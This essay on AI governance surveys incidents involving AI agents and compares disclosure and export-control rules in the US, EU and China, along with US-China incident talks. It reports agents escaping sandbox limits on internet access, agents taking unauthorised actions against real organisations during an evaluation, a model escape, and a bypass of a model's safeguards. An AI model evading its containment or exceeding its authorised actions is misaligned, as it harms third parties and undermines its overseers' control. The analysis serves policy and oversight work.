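Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and disclosed the incident within five days. At about the same time, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI noticed and disclosed the September incident faster than the one in July, but its agents were still getting past their limits two months later.

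Government testers have had accidents too. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Even an institute that specialises in testing dangerous models can lose control of its agents, so an accident at a developer doesn't prove that the developer was unusually careless.

Developers were not always the first to make information public. A leaked draft revealed that Mythos existed, Bloomberg revealed that unauthorised users had accessed it, and Hugging Face announced the July attack. Frontier Security, rather than Moonshot, announced K3's escape. Counting every incident the public eventually heard about therefore makes a developer's record of disclosure look better than counting only those the developer announced first.

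There is no comparable public record of break-ins by agents from Google, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba or 360. These companies may have had better controls, run fewer dangerous tests, or used models less capable of attacking anyone. They may also have had accidents that they kept secret or never noticed.

Suppose two developers each have ten such accidents in a year. One monitors its agents well, notices eight and reports six. The other notices three and reports none. The public would count six accidents at the better-run developer and none at the worse one. OpenAI's slow discovery in July shows that this could happen, since a developer with weaker monitoring and a less alert victim might never have found out.

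Accident counts would be more informative if developers also published how many risky evaluations they had run and let outsiders examine the records. Readers could then distinguish one break-in in ten thousand tests from one in ten, and a developer that reported no accidents could show whether it had looked for any.

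## Rules that slow the spread or compel disclosure

Developers have mostly decided for themselves what to release and what to report. Governments have begun to make some of these decisions, but a rule affects only the developers it binds. Many of the new rules also apply only when a developer releases something, so a developer that releases nothing and says nothing may avoid them entirely.

### The order of 12 June

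On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence for something the general rules may not cover. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This requirement applied even to foreigners working legally in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

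The department published no criteria for its decision. Reports suggest that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards and could get them to find unknown flaws and write exploits. A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, and approved American institutions began to regain access. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the restrictions on both models. Access returned the next day, with tighter safeguards on Fable 5.

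Customers therefore lost Fable 5 for 19 days and Mythos 5 for at least 14. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, and users in allied countries had no warning and usually no claim for compensation. Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations ten days before the order.

Nobody has published a count of the repairs this delayed, but Commey's formula gives a rough idea of the effect. In the earlier example, a defender with a six-month window had a 52% chance of putting protection in place in time. Losing 19 days of access lowers that to between 47% and 50%, depending on when the gap falls. This probably overstates the loss, because it assumes the defender gets nothing done without the model. Other models were still on sale, and most of the delay in repairing software comes from waiting for people.

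The damage to trust may last longer. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of the GPS satellites, which led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, even though it was allied with the United States. A hospital or power company that fears another order has a reason to choose a Chinese open-weight model, because no government can take the model away once it has been downloaded.

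The order withheld little from China. Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese customers, so the order mainly cut off anyone using Fable 5 through a fraudulent account. Chinese developers also had new models of their own. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable 5 became available again, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The order is easier to defend as a way of giving Anthropic time to close a hole in its safeguards, but an order to suspend the models until the hole was closed would have done that without any rule about nationality.

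Lawyers noted that the United States had never before used export controls to stop access to a running model. The same controls could in theory apply to an unreleased model, since letting a foreign employee use it might count as a transfer. But the department has to know about a model before it can write such a letter. It knew about Anthropic's models because Anthropic had announced them, and other developers may conclude that Anthropic would have been safer saying less.

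### Controls on copying and publishing

The January 2025 US scheme, which the Trump administration later withdrew, would have controlled models more generally by requiring licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted published parameters, so a developer could have avoided the control by publishing its model's parameters.

Proposals against distillation include stricter identity checks, sharing information about suspicious accounts between developers, and sanctions on companies that copy models. Identity checks make copying slower and more expensive, but they also deter small defenders, and the Chinese campaigns already used false identities. Sanctions require evidence that a foreign company did the copying, and the American government has published little of it. They also work best against companies that sell something, because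 an intelligence agency that distilled a model for its own use would have no product for investigators to examine and no foreign customers to lose.

A government could require developers to test open-weight models before publishing them, make them delay publication, or forbid them to publish models above some level of hacking skill. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. The case for restriction is much stronger now that GLM-5.3 can write browser exploits. But an American ban would not bind Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, and it would remove American alternatives to their models. Defenders who need to run a model on their own machines would then depend even more on Chinese ones.

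China's government is best placed to stop these releases. Woodward and Rogoyski say Beijing might restrict future models, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. European law can also apply to a Chinese company that offers a model in the EU. The European Commission can order the company to withdraw or recall the model, but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

An older attempt to control hacking software shows how such rules can hurt defenders. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, not including China, that coordinate their export controls. In 2013 it added software for breaking into computers to its control list. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to send details of a flaw to a foreign software maker. In 2017 the group added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents.

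### What disclosure laws require

The laws in the table apply mainly to companies that train very large models.

| | Whom it mainly binds | Who receives incident reports | Deadline after discovery | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Mostly not covered |
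| California's SB 53 | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers, much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Largely as in California |

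The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the parameters and report serious incidents. Providers of open-weight models above the threshold have the same duties. The code of practice that accompanies the law lists offensive hacking among the four risks every signatory must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that didn't sign still have to obey the law, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them.

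These duties begin when a provider puts a model on the European market. The law generally exempts research and testing before then, and its preamble also exempts a model that a company uses only internally, if the company's products don't depend on the model and the model doesn't affect people's rights. The law also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover an agency's secret toolkit, even if the agency belonged to an EU member state.

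California's SB 53 goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally, and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those internal risks. The law therefore covers what developers do inside their own companies, so some experts were too sweeping when they said after the Hugging Face break-in that existing regulation doesn't.

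However, SB 53 defines its risks narrowly. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its hacking provision covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002's espionage campaign would not have qualified, because people approved the important steps and the known damage was far below the threshold.

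SB 53's definition of a reportable incident leaves an even bigger gap. A developer has to report the theft of its model's parameters only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign agency secretly copied Mythos 5, Anthropic would not have to tell California until somebody got hurt. The European code gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's parameters. The European rule is much better on this point, because such a theft is one of the most dangerous things a developer can keep secret.

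Shorter deadlines would not have made much difference at Hugging Face. OpenAI had admitted its role by 22 July, the date of a BBC report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. That was two days after it traced the attack to its own agents, sooner than even New York's 72-hour deadline would have required. The longer delay came before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and all these deadlines start only when the developer knows. SB 53 may not have required a report at all. Nobody was injured, so the most relevant part of its definition of a reportable incident covers models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls.

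Defenders may not learn much from the reports. California keeps them out of public records and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027, though it can pass reports to the federal government. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their own products within 24 hours, but only once attackers are exploiting them. None of these laws requires a developer to report the flaws its model finds in other people's software, however many it finds.

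State laws, including California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's law, cannot bind the NSA or a foreign intelligence service. They can reach a private American developer that stays silent, but only if the authorities find out that it has something to report. SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, and such warnings may be the most likely way for the authorities to find out.

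### China's duties

China has no comprehensive AI law yet, though it said in May that it was speeding up work on one, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Its main rules for chatbots and similar services are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The measures require providers whose services could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company that built a hacking toolkit only for the Ministry of State Security would fit that exemption.

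Separate rules on network incidents took effect in November 2025. They require organisations that run networks to report the more serious incidents within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved, compared with 15 days in California. But the rules are about damage to networks, so they apply more clearly to the victim of an attack than to a developer whose agents attacked somebody else.

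Together with the 48-hour rule on vulnerabilities, these duties give the Chinese government a lot of information and the public very little. A Chinese developer can therefore comply with the law and still look silent to everyone outside the government. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

### Government testing

When a developer discloses little, a government can test its model instead, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If anyone can already download the parameters, the government can use a bad result to warn defenders, but it is too late to stop the release. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the parameters, though they had no power to make Moonshot wait.

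A closed model is harder to test without the developer's help. An institute could buy access like any other customer, but the safeguards would hide some of the model's ability, and the developer could watch the tests. It can't test an unreleased model unless the developer cooperates. An American executive order from June 2026 set up a process for reviewing leading models before release, but a model that its developer never plans to release has no release date to trigger a review.

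The United States briefly had a rule better suited to silent companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, how they protected the parameters, and the results of safety tests. The duty began during development and applied even if the company didn't plan to release the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar rule today would cover a secretive American company if its training run were large enough, but the reports would go to the government, and other defenders would learn nothing from them unless officials passed on a warning.

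### The US–China incident channel

Neither the United States nor China can legally compel the other's government to disclose its hacking toolkit, so disclosure would require an agreement between them. They took a small first step in September 2026, when officials held their first AI dialogue during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington soon afterwards, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

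The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", while *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, called it AI. More importantly, the White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, as *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek trade publication InfoCom, points out.

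Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted the November talks to settle which incidents to report, how soon, and what should happen if a country fails to report one. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), from a Chinese state-media commentary account, lists these questions. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more general aims. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two countries would share methods for testing models and create a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested discussing the spread of hacking capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

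It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That was a leaders' meeting, with trade and Taiwan also to discuss. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, said the two sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. But in early December The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

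At the Shenzhen summit, the US and China reached an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement and that the public heard of it from Bessent. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

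If the channel works, it will be most useful after an accident. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would see an American intrusion into critical infrastructure and might prepare to retaliate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warned that it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way. A quick call between officials who already know each other would help, especially before the victim noticed the break-in.

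The officials can only pass on incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree which ones were serious enough to pass on. American reporting duties currently come mainly from states, and a report that reached California on the fifteenth day would be too late to calm a crisis.

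The channel binds only governments, and only loosely, so it doesn't require them to reveal a secret model or a stockpile of flaws. A government could also misuse it by calling a deliberate attack an accident. To be believed, a government might have to show the other side records of what its agents did, and those records could reveal how the agents got in.

### Why software is hard to verify

This is an example of a wider problem with arms control. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but inspectors may learn things that make the inspected country easier to attack. If no level of inspection is both revealing enough and safe enough, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspectors looking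 for banned weapons could also learn things that would help a government bomb the country.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can rule out a deal. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 points to each side, and each will trust it only if inspectors would catch at least 70% of cheating. Counting missile silos catches 80% and reveals secrets worth 3 points, so a deal is possible. Testing one copy of a hacking model also reveals secrets worth 3 points but catches only 20% of cheating, because the state may have a better model elsewhere. Searching every government computer catches 80% but reveals secrets worth 15 points, which is more than the agreement is worth. Neither kind of inspection makes a deal on hacking models possible.

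The middle case is weak because a model is a set of files. A state could show inspectors a model with its hacking skills removed and keep the original on a drive in another building. Even a test done in good faith might miss skills that a better harness or a little more training would bring out. Inspectors also couldn't ban every model that can write exploits without banning the best coding assistants, which companies need for ordinary work and defenders need to repair software.

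The full search fails because an inspector who sees an exploit can get the flaw patched or pass a copy of the exploit to an intelligence agency at home, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has counted it.

Chips are easier to check than models. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, so two states could agree to limit or report the biggest training runs without looking at any exploits. But inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing, and they could easily miss a finished model running against a few targets or a small cluster training a model equivalent to last year's.

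Narrower promises are easier to verify. If a government promises to report flaws in widely used software, the software's maker can confirm that the reports arrived and that the flaws were real. The government could also publish a cryptographic hash of each report before the patch is ready, as Anthropic did with its findings, and release the report later to prove it had the report by that date. This would show which flaws the government disclosed, but not how many it kept secret.
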